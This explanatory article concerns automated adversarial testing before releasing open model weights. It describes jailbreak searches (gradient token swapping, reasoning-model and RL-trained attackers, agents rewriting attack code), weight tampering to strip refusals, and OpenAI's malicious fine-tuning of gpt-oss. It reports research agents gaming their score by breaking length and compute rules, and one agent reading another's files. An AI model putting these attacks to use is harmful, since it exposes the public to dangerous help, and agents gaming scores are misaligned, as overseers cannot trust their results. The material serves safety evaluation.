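# Automated adversarial testing as a condition for releasing AI model weights

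## What changes when a model's weights are published

Automated adversarial testing uses software to search for ways to make an AI model misbehave, much as a hostile user would. A company that plans to publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download can make publication depend on the result. If the search draws dangerous help out of the model, such as usable instructions for a biological weapon, the company keeps the weights private. Testing before publication is particularly useful because nobody can take published weights back, so a danger discovered later remains in the copies people have downloaded.

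The language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, very large sets of simple units joined by connections. Each weight sets the strength of one connection. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples, and the final weights are saved in files that another computer can load and run. Copying these files costs almost nothing, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

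In the longest stage of training, a model learns from an enormous body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, including some that its developer would prefer it not share. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to adapt the model to a purpose. Refusal training is a type of fine-tuning in which the examples pair harmful requests with refusals, so that the model learns to decline similar requests. It changes how the model responds but usually doesn't remove the knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have found it hard to remove what a model has learned.

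Most people use AI models as a service. They send a prompt to computers that the developer controls, the model runs there, and they get back only the answer. With an open-weight model, users download its weights and run it on their own computer or a rented one. Some arrangements fall between the two, such as services that let customers fine-tune a model without access to its weights. An open-weight model is also not necessarily open source. Meta's Llama models, for example, have downloadable weights but come with restrictive licences and no training code.

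Publishing a model's weights lets users keep sensitive data on their own machines. It also lets researchers with little money study a strong model's internals or adapt it to languages that commercial firms neglect. Thinking Machines, which publishes models itself, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that without strong open models, the expertise to train and deploy AI could end up in a few laboratories. Blocking publication therefore means losing these benefits, even when the test works as intended.

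### What the developer gives up

A developer that runs a model as a service can change it, limit it or switch it off, and can see what its users are doing. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), an article on terrorist misuse of AI, contrasts this with published weights, which anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and pass on.

When someone asks a hosted model for help with a crime, a filter, often a separate and smaller model, may block the request before the main model receives it, and another may check the answer before it reaches the user. These filters are not part of the weights. A developer can publish them alongside the model, but whoever runs the model can leave them off. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still finds them useful against accidents and against people without much skill. The Next Web's *Open-weight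 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that the Chinese developer Z.ai can protect the service it hosts but has no such protection to offer once other people run the weights on their own hardware.

If the request gets past the filters, the developer of a served model may still notice it. *Threat Intelligence* describes how staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detect suspicious activity, investigate it, identify who is responsible where they can, and ban the accounts. In one analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail to study. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas of harm, among them fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.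 These reports show that misuse occurs, but they are poor evidence of how well the monitoring works because they don't show how much misuse went unnoticed.

A developer that has published its weights has no usage records for copies running elsewhere and no accounts to close. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the social enterprise Concordia AI and Z.ai, describes a developer in this position as unable to detect a pattern of abuse or trace a given misuse to its source. The developer can look for indirect signs, such as altered copies that appear on public sites, but Tse and colleagues concede that these do not fully make up for the missing information.

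Publishing a model's weights also limits the developer's ability to repair it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it served to the public. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month and which OpenAI cannot roll back in the same way. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and anyone who wants the fault can keep the old files. Served models have many faults too, but their developers can patch them. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, meaning tricks that work across many different harmful requests, in two such models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

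As a last resort, a developer can try to withdraw a model after publishing its weights, but only with limited effect. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take the model down, which is a real obstacle for casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but a determined person will find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a developer can also speed the decline in a dangerous model's use by offering a safer replacement. Licence terms forbid some uses, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, doubt that they restrain much, and cite allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work despite an explicit prohibition.

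After publication, the developer depends mainly on safeguards built into the weights. These are refusal training and any gaps in the model's knowledge created by filtering dangerous material out of the training text. Services that let customers fine-tune a hosted model fall between published weights and plain question-and-answer access. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, accepts that it allows more misuse than question-and-answer access, but the provider can still monitor customers and cut them off.

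Publishing a model's weights also can't be undone, whereas a decision to delay can be. A developer that holds a model back in March can still publish it in June, having lost three months of whatever good the model would have done. This asymmetry is the main argument for doing the hardest testing before publication and accepting some false alarms.

### Two kinds of attacker

Some attackers leave the model unchanged and look for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. They may reword a request, surround it with other text or attach an image. Jailbreaks can work on hosted models as well as downloaded ones, but they are easier to find with the weights. An attacker running the model privately can make hundreds of attempts without being banned, and can use the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to a prompt bring the model closer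 to complying. The attacker may also discover weaknesses that similar closed models share.

Other attackers change the model itself, either by training it further on examples they choose or by interfering with its internal signals while it runs. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) call this tampering in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Attackers may tamper with a model to remove its refusals, which is often inexpensive, or to add a dangerous skill it lacked. They ordinarily need a copy of the weights, but hosted fine-tuning services give customers some of the same power, and researchers have used such services to override the safeguards of closed models.

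Tse and colleagues group the people who might tamper with a large model according to their means. Ordinary users run the model as it comes and borrow published jailbreaks. Skilled developers can fine-tune it with public tools on a single server, professional teams can retrain it fully, and a few organisations have resources comparable to those of the model's developer. The largest open-weight models need a lot of hardware even to run, which keeps many people out. This barrier protects less than it seems to, because once a professional team has removed the safeguards and published the altered model, an ordinary user with adequate hardware can download it. Casper and colleagues report that there are already thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

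Testing has been slow to account for this. *TamperBench* (2026), a paper on measuring how well safeguards survive modification, observes that evaluators often examine only the original model, with its safety training intact. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarially fine-tuning it before release. Thinking Machines has since reported doing so with its Inkling models. The omission matters because, according to the UK AI Security Institute, a tester who only sends inputs and reads outputs cannot assess what a modified copy would do.

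### What makes a test a release test

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail, as an adversary would. People can do it by hand or automate it with an attack search, in which a program proposes attacks, a judge (a person or another model) scores the target's response to each one, and the program uses the scores to propose better attacks. The same loop can look for prompts or for ways of altering the weights. No search can cover every possible prompt. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and Che and colleagues point out that there are vastly more strings of twenty tokens than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour a search finds is therefore a lower bound on the worst the model can do.

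In a hypothetical example, a safety team tests a model whose weights the developer wants to publish. The team enters a fixed list of 100 harmful requests, and the model refuses them all. The team then runs an automated search that rewords the requests and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to answering. After thousands of attempts, the search gets direct answers to 12 of the requests. Finally, the team retrains a copy of the model to comply, and the copy answers all 100 requests in their original wording.

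The 100 refusals are what someone gets by asking plainly and giving up at the first no, which is hardly an attack. The 12 answers are what a patient person can get by changing only the input. The retrained copy represents what an attacker can get by changing the model, without needing any of the 12 jailbreaks. If the developer spent a month training the model to resist those jailbreaks, it would not hinder anyone who could repeat the retraining.

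A fixed list of prompts takes few resources to run and gives scores that people can compare across models. But it cannot adapt to the model being tested, and a developer can train a model, knowingly or not, on the prompts in the list.

Suppose a biologist reads the copy's answers to questions in her field and finds that most of them repeat a textbook and several are wrong. She is evaluating the model's capabilities, not whether it refuses. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes capability evaluation as systematic testing of how well a model performs tasks relevant to a risk. Evaluators may use automated questions, expert red teams, or trials that measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. When a model's weights are open, evaluating the unmodified model can mislead, because refusals may hide what it knows and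 further training may add to it. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced outsider could extract from it.

In much red teaming, testers report their findings, and the developer fixes what it can, describes the remaining problems in the model's documentation, and publishes the weights on the planned day. A release test may use the same techniques, but its result can stop or delay publication under a rule the developer committed to before seeing the result.

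Tse and colleagues propose such a rule. Their framework sorts models into zones. A model that crosses a red line in an area such as biological threats or cyber offence falls into the red zone, and its developer suspends or postpones release until it has evaluated the model again. Zhang finds the same if-then form in many large developers' published safety policies, and warns that it is unclear whether the commitments would hold under pressure. Thinking Machines ran demanding tests on Inkling but has said it has yet to publish the conditions under which it would stop a release.

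Whether the weights are published can depend on how the rule is worded. If the developer of the hypothetical model had promised to withhold the weights whenever a retrained copy gave better biological help than models already available for download, it could still publish them despite the 100 lost refusals, because the answers were textbook material. If the rule had counted only successful jailbreaks, the 12 answers could have prevented publication.

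## How automated systems search for new attacks on prompts

An automated attack search tries prompts on the target model, scores the responses and builds new prompts from the prompts whose responses scored best. It repeats this cycle until an attack succeeds or it uses up its search budget, which is the computing, queries, money or time the tester allows.

A search needs some way to measure near misses. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request, and the program tries 20 rewordings. The model refuses 19 of them and answers the other with a vague but relevant paragraph, which the judge scores two out of five. The program then makes 20 variations on that wording, and one of them gets a more specific answer. If the judge could only mark responses as successes or failures, all of the first 20 attempts would have scored zero, and the program would have had no basis for choosing which one to vary.

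Methods differ mainly in what the program changes on each pass. It may swap individual tokens, rewrite whole messages, adjust the weights of a second model that writes the attacks, or edit the attack software itself. Methods also differ in how much access to the target model they need. Black-box methods only send inputs and read outputs, so anyone with an account on a hosted service can use them. White-box methods also use the model's weights. Publishing the weights lets anyone use both kinds, so a release test that only sends prompts would leave out attacks that the public could then run.

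### Swapping tokens with the help of gradients

Until 2023 people found most jailbreaks by hand, because the automatic methods that fooled image models by slightly changing pixels did poorly on text, where an attacker can only swap one token for another. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that reliably made safety-trained models comply with harmful requests. It adds a string of tokens after the request, chosen to make the model begin its reply by agreeing to help. Once a reply has begun this way, the model tends to continue with the harmful content.

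The program needs a number that falls as the model gets closer to the desired opening. The usual choice is the token-forcing loss:

L(x) = −[log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

Here x is everything the model reads, including the added string, and t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the opening the attacker wants. The term p(t₂ | x, t₁) is the probability that the model produces t₂ after reading x and producing t₁. Taking logarithms turns a product of probabilities into a sum, and the minus sign means that a lower loss corresponds to a more probable opening. If the model gives each of three target tokens a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 2.1. At 0.9 each, it is about 0.3, and at 1 it is zero.

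Trying every possible swap would take too long, so the program shortlists swaps using the gradient of the loss, which estimates how the loss would change with a different token at each position. These estimates are rough, so the program then runs the model on a sample of the shortlisted swaps to measure the actual loss for each, and keeps the best.

Calculating the gradient requires the weights, but the resulting attacks can work on models whose weights are private. Zou and colleagues got harmful behaviour from the open model Vicuna on 99 of 100 test requests. Strings they had developed on open models also worked up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% of the time on Claude. They suspected that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, a company that releases a smaller model related to its closed one has reason to test both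 models against any attack it finds.

The main weakness of this approach is that the loss measures only the opening of the answer. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) points out that models often repeat the agreeable opening and then refuse, so an attack can reach a very low loss and get nothing useful. *NonTextual Target Attack* (2025) observes that aiming at one fixed string explores only a small part of the harmful output a model could produce. The search may therefore fail on a model that would have given the same help in other words, and for a release test this error is worse than the first.

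Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, call the usual loss inconsistent, meaning that a better score does not guarantee a stronger attack. Their search program instead maximises the probability that the model's own response to the input is harmful, P(harmful | x). This fits the tester's purpose much better, but the program has to generate and judge responses during the search. A safety team that keeps the simpler loss should at least judge the model's finished answers, and should not pass a model because the loss is high.

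### Language models that rewrite their own attacks

A language model can also write attacks in ordinary language. It analyzes the target's reply to find out why an attempt failed, then tries another wording, which requires only black-box access. Early versions from 2023, such as PAIR, refined a single prompt and sent each attempt in a new conversation. Later multi-turn versions continue one conversation with the target, so the attacker can start with harmless questions and escalate.

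In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver tested how well off-the-shelf reasoning models can jailbreak other models. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and in this study the target models could not see that text. The researchers gave four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B) instructions and one of 70 harmful goals at a time. Each attacker then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models, without further human help. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

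The study's headline success rate of 97.14% counts a goal as reached if any of the four attackers drew a top-scoring reply from any of the nine targets, which happened for 68 of the 70 goals. Results varied widely by target. DeepSeek-V3 gave top-scoring replies on 90% of the goals, GPT-4o on 61%, and Claude 4 Sonnet on less than 3%. A release test concerns one model, so its developer would learn very little from the pooled figure.

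The choice of attacker made a large difference. DeepSeek-R1 reached the top score on 90% of the goals and Qwen3 on only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, or got confused about its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. A tester who used only Qwen3 would have thought the targets much safer than they were. Hagendorff and colleagues also gave the same attack instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, and it drew only four top-scoring replies in 900. Sending the harmful requests directly to the targets rarely worked either, and even the weakest target gave a top-scoring reply to only about 4% of them.

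These attackers were less autonomous than the study's title suggests. They did not appear able to succeed when given only a brief instruction to jailbreak the target. They needed guidance on handling refusals and a list of persuasive strategies, and they mostly kept to that list. This kind of search is good at applying known forms of persuasion to a new model and adapting them to its replies, but it may not discover weaknesses that nobody has described.

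In a small test, Hagendorff and colleagues attached a fixed safety reminder to every message the target received, after which only five of 900 prompts from DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring reply. A filter that flags improbable text can catch the gibberish that token swapping tends to produce. Anyone running downloaded weights can leave out both the reminder and the filter, so a release test has to include both model-written prompts and token swapping, even if a hosted service would stop one of them.

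*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, November 2025) compared single-prompt attacks with attacks spread over a conversation on eight open-weight models. The researchers, from Cisco, sent each model 1,024 single prompts. They also used a set of 499 conversations, mostly of five to ten turns, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo pursued one of 96 harmful goals using one of five preset strategies, such as gradual escalation or splitting a request into innocent-looking parts. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of attempts the scorer judged successful.

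| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 87% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 86% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18% | 80% |
| Phi-4 | 6% | 54% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15% | 26% |

The average attack success rate rises from 13% with single prompts to 64% in conversations. Single-prompt tests also give a misleading ranking of the models. Single prompts succeed equally often against Phi-4 and gpt-oss-20b, but conversational attacks succeed considerably more often against Phi-4. Gemma is more vulnerable than either model to single prompts but less vulnerable than both in conversation.

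The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The conversations and the single prompts were tested on different sets of goals, so the gap is not purely an effect of length. GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored the conversations it had led, and Cisco, which sells this kind of testing, warns of errors in both directions. Chang and colleagues credit Gemma's result to Google's attention to safety, but Gemma was also by far the smallest of the eight models and may have been worse at giving useful answers of any kind.

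GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model without reasoning training, did well as an attacker in Cisco's test, while DeepSeek-V3 failed in that role for Hagendorff and colleagues. Part of this difference probably arises because Cisco counted any breach of the target's safety rules, while the other study counted only answers with the top score. Percentages from tests that count different things can't show which model is safer.

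### Training attackers and keeping them varied

The attackers described so far start each new goal with the same abilities. Reinforcement learning can improve an attacker model between goals by scoring its attempts and adjusting its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's use in red teaming to 2022, when Perez and colleagues rewarded one language model for drawing toxic replies from another.

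The method that Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, use themselves compares attempts in groups. The attacker tries the same harmful goal several times, and the training program calculates an advantage for each attempt:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the attempt's reward, between 0 and 1, μ is the average reward in the group, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. If four attempts score 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8, the average is 0.25. The last attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and the two failures about −0.8, so training makes the attacker more likely to write attempts like the last one. If all four score zero, the attacker learns nothing from the group, so the researchers also reward it for prompts that are coherent and stay on the goal, even when the target refuses.

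The best attacker, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, had up to five turns per conversation. It succeeded on 90% and 91% of the goals in two benchmarks against GPT-4.1, its training target, compared with about 60% before training. It also succeeded 82% to 93% of the time against three models that were not used in its training. The method doesn't require access to the target's weights, but it does require an attacker whose weights the tester can train and enough queries to train it.

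Using a model with its refusals removed may not save testers that effort, because removing refusals makes a model willing to write attacks without making it good at writing them. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried several such models against GPT-4.1, and the models' success rates ranged from 11% to 55%.

A trained attacker tends to keep exploiting a weakness once it has found one, because training rewards whatever works. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw their attacker settle on a narrow set of framings. They tried two remedies that encourage more varied tokens, but neither solved the problem. A 90% success rate may therefore reflect one flaw found repeatedly. That could be enough to fail a model, but a developer that fixed the flaw would know little about any others.

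Evolutionary methods preserve variety more directly. Rainbow Teaming (2024) sorts attacks into a grid by type of harm and style of attack. The program alters existing attacks and keeps the best one in each cell, so only a stronger attack of the same kind can replace it. The grid also limits the search to the kinds of attack its designers chose to include.

Developers can also train the attacker and the target together, so the target keeps facing new attacks. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), one model plays both roles, a judge scores each response from 1 to 5, and any gain for the attacker is an equal loss for the target. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines two ways such training goes wrong.

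They call the first strategy collapse. Their grid has 12 risk categories and 10 attack styles, for 120 cells. If p is the share of attacks in each cell, the entropy H(p) = −Σ p log p measures how evenly the attacks are spread. Dividing by log 120 gives 1 for a perfectly even spread and 0 when all attacks fall in one cell. The attacker has collapsed if this ratio drops below a chosen threshold.

The other fault is forgetting, in which the defender loses its resistance to earlier attacks as the attacker switches to new ones. Yu and colleagues test for this by replaying attacks that once succeeded and checking whether their success rate has risen, on average, by more than a set tolerance. To prevent forgetting, they store successful attacks and regularly mix some into the defender's training. They counter collapse by giving the attacker extra reward for using neglected cells.

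The resulting attacker succeeded 68% of the time on average against four models outside its training, compared with 33% for the same kind of attacker without training. An attacker from MAGIC, an earlier method of joint training, succeeded 14% of the time at the same stage, which was worse than with no training. Late in training, the DACE attacker used 88% of the cells and MAGIC's used 46%. Their evenness ratios were much closer, at about 0.72 and 0.71. DACE used many more kinds of attack, but still relied mostly on a few of them.

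A model trained to resist one attacker can remain vulnerable to others. When Yu and colleagues matched each round's defender with the attacker from the same round, at most 3.4% of attacks succeeded. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack not used in the training, their version of Qwen2.5-7B still failed on 43% of requests, down from 75% before training. Multi-turn attacks, with ten strategies to try on each request, succeeded on 79.1%, down from 94.9%. A developer that reported only the success rate of the attacker used in training could make a vulnerable model look almost immune, so a release test should use an attacker that the model has not trained against.

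### Agents that write the attack program

In all these methods, people write the search program. A coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files, run software and act on the results, can also rewrite that program.

In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) had the agent Claude Code edit a file that controls how attacks are generated. A separate program, which the agent could not change, ran the attacks and had three judge models vote on each response. The agent studied which techniques had worked on which targets, formed a hypothesis and edited the file. It kept the edit only if the score improved. Attack success made up 60% of the score, and the rest came from variety, novelty and coverage of different harms and targets. The process needed only black-box access. Two runs cost $116 and took about 15 hours.

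Gautam and colleagues tested whether rewriting the program helped by limiting what the agent could change when attacking GPT-4.1. When it could adjust only numerical settings, attacks in the later cycles succeeded 46% of the time. The success rate rose to 64% when the agent could add new written techniques, and to 79% when it could edit the whole program. The comparison covers only GPT-4.1, so the advantage may be larger or smaller on a better-defended model.

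The agent's first techniques worked only 1% to 2% of the time on GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. It made progress after adopting two others, one that disguises the text of a request and one that exploits long inputs. The final set of 200 prompts succeeded 12% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 27% on o4-mini. Gautam and colleagues call the new techniques discoveries, but the agent's instructions included a list of attack techniques and hints for stronger models, so it is hard to know how much the agent invented.

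When the researchers retried the successful prompts, only about 29% worked again against GPT-5.4 and 43% against o4-mini, because models choose their words partly at random. The overall success rates barely changed between runs, though. A tester should repeat each attack several times, and a developer should not assume it has fixed a jailbreak just because the prompt fails once.

### The Claudini experiments

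*Claudini* (2026) had coding agents try to design better white-box algorithms for swapping tokens. The agents wrote programs that search for attack strings, rather than writing the strings themselves. Most runs used Claude Opus 4.6. The agent started with the code and results of 33 earlier methods, published between 2019 and 2026, and a program that measured the token-forcing loss. In each cycle it read the results so far, proposed a new algorithm, wrote the code, ran it on a computing cluster and used the outcome to plan the next attempt. The researchers could step in if it got stuck or began to cheat.

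Every method had the same limit on computing, measured in floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps), so no algorithm could win just by running longer. The researchers also held back some targets for the final comparison, so that an algorithm could not win by fitting the examples the agent had used to develop it.

The first experiment attacked gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on one harmful request, with a limit of 10¹⁵ operations per trial. The final test used 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and allowed 300 times as much computing per attack. The agent's best algorithm succeeded on 80% of them, and the best from a separate run on 75%. The strongest earlier method reached 48%. Earlier methods had achieved lower losses than the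 agent's on the development request, but they succeeded less often on the new ones. *Claudini* describes tuned versions of the earlier methods only for its other experiment, so better settings might account for some of the gap.

For that other experiment, the agent practised on a harmless task, making three small models produce random sequences of tokens. Random sequences have no meaning to exploit, so an algorithm has to be good at the search itself. The researchers then applied the best algorithms to Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model the agent had not encountered, which Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model is processing for someone else. The attack had to make the model output a particular word instead of following the user's instruction. On 50 new instructions, with a limit of 10¹⁸ operations, the best algorithms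 succeeded every time. The strongest earlier method succeeded 82% of the time, even with settings improved by an automatic tuning tool.

In the first experiment, success meant that a safety filter labelled a harmful request as safe, and in the second it meant that a model produced one harmless word. Neither result measures whether a general-purpose model would give dangerous help. The experiments do show that agents can make white-box search considerably stronger, and *Claudini* argues that a defence should have to survive such a search before anyone trusts it. A release test would still have to run the improved search on the model being released and judge that model's answers.

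On Llama-2-7B, one of the models used in development, several earlier methods had lower losses than any of the agent's algorithms, although the agent's best algorithms did better on average across five models. A safety team with spare computing power should therefore run a few different algorithms rather than only the one with the best average.

Most of the agents' progress came from combining parts of published methods and tuning the result. The few new ideas mainly helped stalled searches start improving again. The resulting attacks still beat every earlier method, which suggests that testers have been getting less out of known attacks than they could. *Claudini* treats the results as a lower bound on what research agents can do, partly because its agents had to evaluate complete attacks and could not easily explore half-formed ideas.

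The agents relied heavily on the library of earlier work. With all 33 methods, Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the loss on the random-sequence task to 0.12. Starting with only the 2023 method of Zou and colleagues, it reached 2.12, although it had internet access and found another published method. GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 with the library and 6.03 without it. A developer that gives an agent an old or incomplete collection of attacks may therefore get a weak search, and passing it would be weak evidence that the model resists attacks.

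Some agents improved their scores without improving their attacks. In the first run against the safeguard model, the agent ran out of legitimate ideas after about 95 versions. It then began using longer strings than the rules allowed, searching for random starting points that happened to score well, and getting around the computing limit by starting each attempt from the previous best string. The loss on the development request fell sharply, but the attacks showed no real gain on the held-out requests.

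Testing on held-out examples did not reveal every shortcut. On the random-sequence task, GPT-5.5 noticed within eight attempts that it could put the desired output into the input at the start. This works for any random sequence, so the algorithm also scored extremely well on held-out sequences. Its weakness showed only on Meta-SecAlign, where it did worse than the tuned earlier methods. In a separate run, a GPT-5.5 agent discovered that a Claude agent was using the same computers, read its solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers then stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

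In a release test, this behaviour could produce a false pass, because an agent may use up its budget lowering the number it is scored on without finding real weaknesses. The safety team should prevent the agent from changing the scoring program or the computing limit, and should check the best algorithms on a different kind of task as well as on new examples. For two searches to count as independent evidence, the team must also keep each agent from reading the other's files.

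## Automated tests that alter the weights

Refusal training usually leaves the dangerous knowledge in a model's weights, so even if the model resists every jailbreak prompt an automated search tries, someone can still retrain it within minutes to comply with harmful requests.

Che and colleagues measured how much more an attacker gains by tampering with a model than by prompting it. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model. Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget a subject, in this case biology that might help someone build a weapon. They checked what remained with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge, on which guessing scores about 25%. Then they tried five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. The table shows the original model and four of the unlearned ones. The last column rates general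 conversation, because a model that has lost the ability to answer anything will also do badly on the biology test.

| Unlearning method | WMDP-Bio before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

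Prompt attacks barely raised the RR model's score, so a tester who used only prompts would have thought the knowledge was gone. Tampering with the weights brought the score back to 66%, close to its original level. A stronger prompt search might have recovered more than these five prompt attacks did, but it would have needed to recover far more to match tampering. Che and colleagues could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. TAR was the most resistant method, but the model it produced could hardly hold a conversation.

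Tampering tests also give some information about a model's vulnerability to prompt attacks. Fine-tuning generally recovered more suppressed capability than the best of the five prompt attacks, and models that resisted tampering tended to resist prompt attacks too. Che and colleagues therefore suggest using tampering tests to estimate cautiously what undiscovered jailbreaks could achieve, even for closed models.

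### Removing refusals and adding skill

Finding out whether an attacker can remove a model's refusals is a separate task from finding out how capable an attacker could make the model, and the two take very different amounts of work.

An attacker can remove a model's refusals with little time or computing power, either by fine-tuning it on examples of compliance or by editing the weights directly to weaken the internal signal that leads to a refusal. Russinovich (2026) writes in *Fool's Gold* that a direct edit, which requires no training, takes minutes on consumer hardware, and that altered versions of essentially every popular model appear within days of its release. Casper and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone leading safety training methods within dozens of steps. A safety team can therefore assume that attackers will have a copy without refusals, but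 it still has to make its own to measure the model's knowledge.

It is harder to test how capable an attacker could make the model at dangerous tasks. An attacker with money and expertise can train the copy on those tasks, give it tools such as a web browser, and keep whatever works. Doing this as a test is called malicious fine-tuning. The result depends heavily on how much money, data and skill the tester assumes the attacker has. In the earlier hypothetical test, where the retrained copy gave mostly textbook answers, the team had shown only that retraining could remove the refusals, not whether further training could make the answers useful to a weapon maker.

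Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a model with safeguards and the same model with them removed widens with model size. They regard worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before an open release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that leading developers were doing such testing thoroughly.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

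The most detailed public example is OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They did this to compare the copies with models already available, and to help OpenAI judge whether an attacker could bring the model to "High" capability, a threshold in the company's internal safety policy. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

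The imagined adversary has technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars, but can't afford to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Such an adversary is far more capable than a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals at home. The OpenAI researchers could also use the company's own training methods, which outsiders don't have.

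The testers first cut refusals to near 0% with a further round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. With light tuning, the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. On a test of long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained model scored above the human expert baseline.

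For the biology run, the researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned, because OpenAI had earlier found that browsing raises scores on biology risk tests. They added specialist questions from public and internal collections. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers had OpenAI's o3 model insert errors into existing procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them. Even after this training, gpt-oss stayed below the expert baseline at debugging procedures.

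OpenAI mainly compared the tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below High. The tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than a version of o3 without refusals on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, but lower on OpenAI's three other biology tests. On four more tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, the two did about equally well on average. Scoring below o3 offers limited reassurance because o3 was already close to the threshold. It had exceeded the expert baseline on three of the four biology evaluations OpenAI used for it.

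Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the four, but mostly by small margins. It roughly tied with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, did slightly better than DeepSeek at finding errors in procedures, and was within the margin of error of all three on the long written answers. It was clearly ahead on only one of the four tests, a new one about troubleshooting unpublished procedures, where the untuned gpt-oss also beat the other three models. On the SecureBio tests, the tuned model beat DeepSeek with browsing by about three to five points.

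The cybersecurity run used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a terminal with security tools and could browse the web, except for sites that contained solutions. The researchers held back the professional-level challenges for the final test. On those, the tuned model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was smaller than the margin of error, and both did worse than o3. Other methods of improving the model's performance, such as training it on a stronger model's successful attempts, added at most four percentage points.

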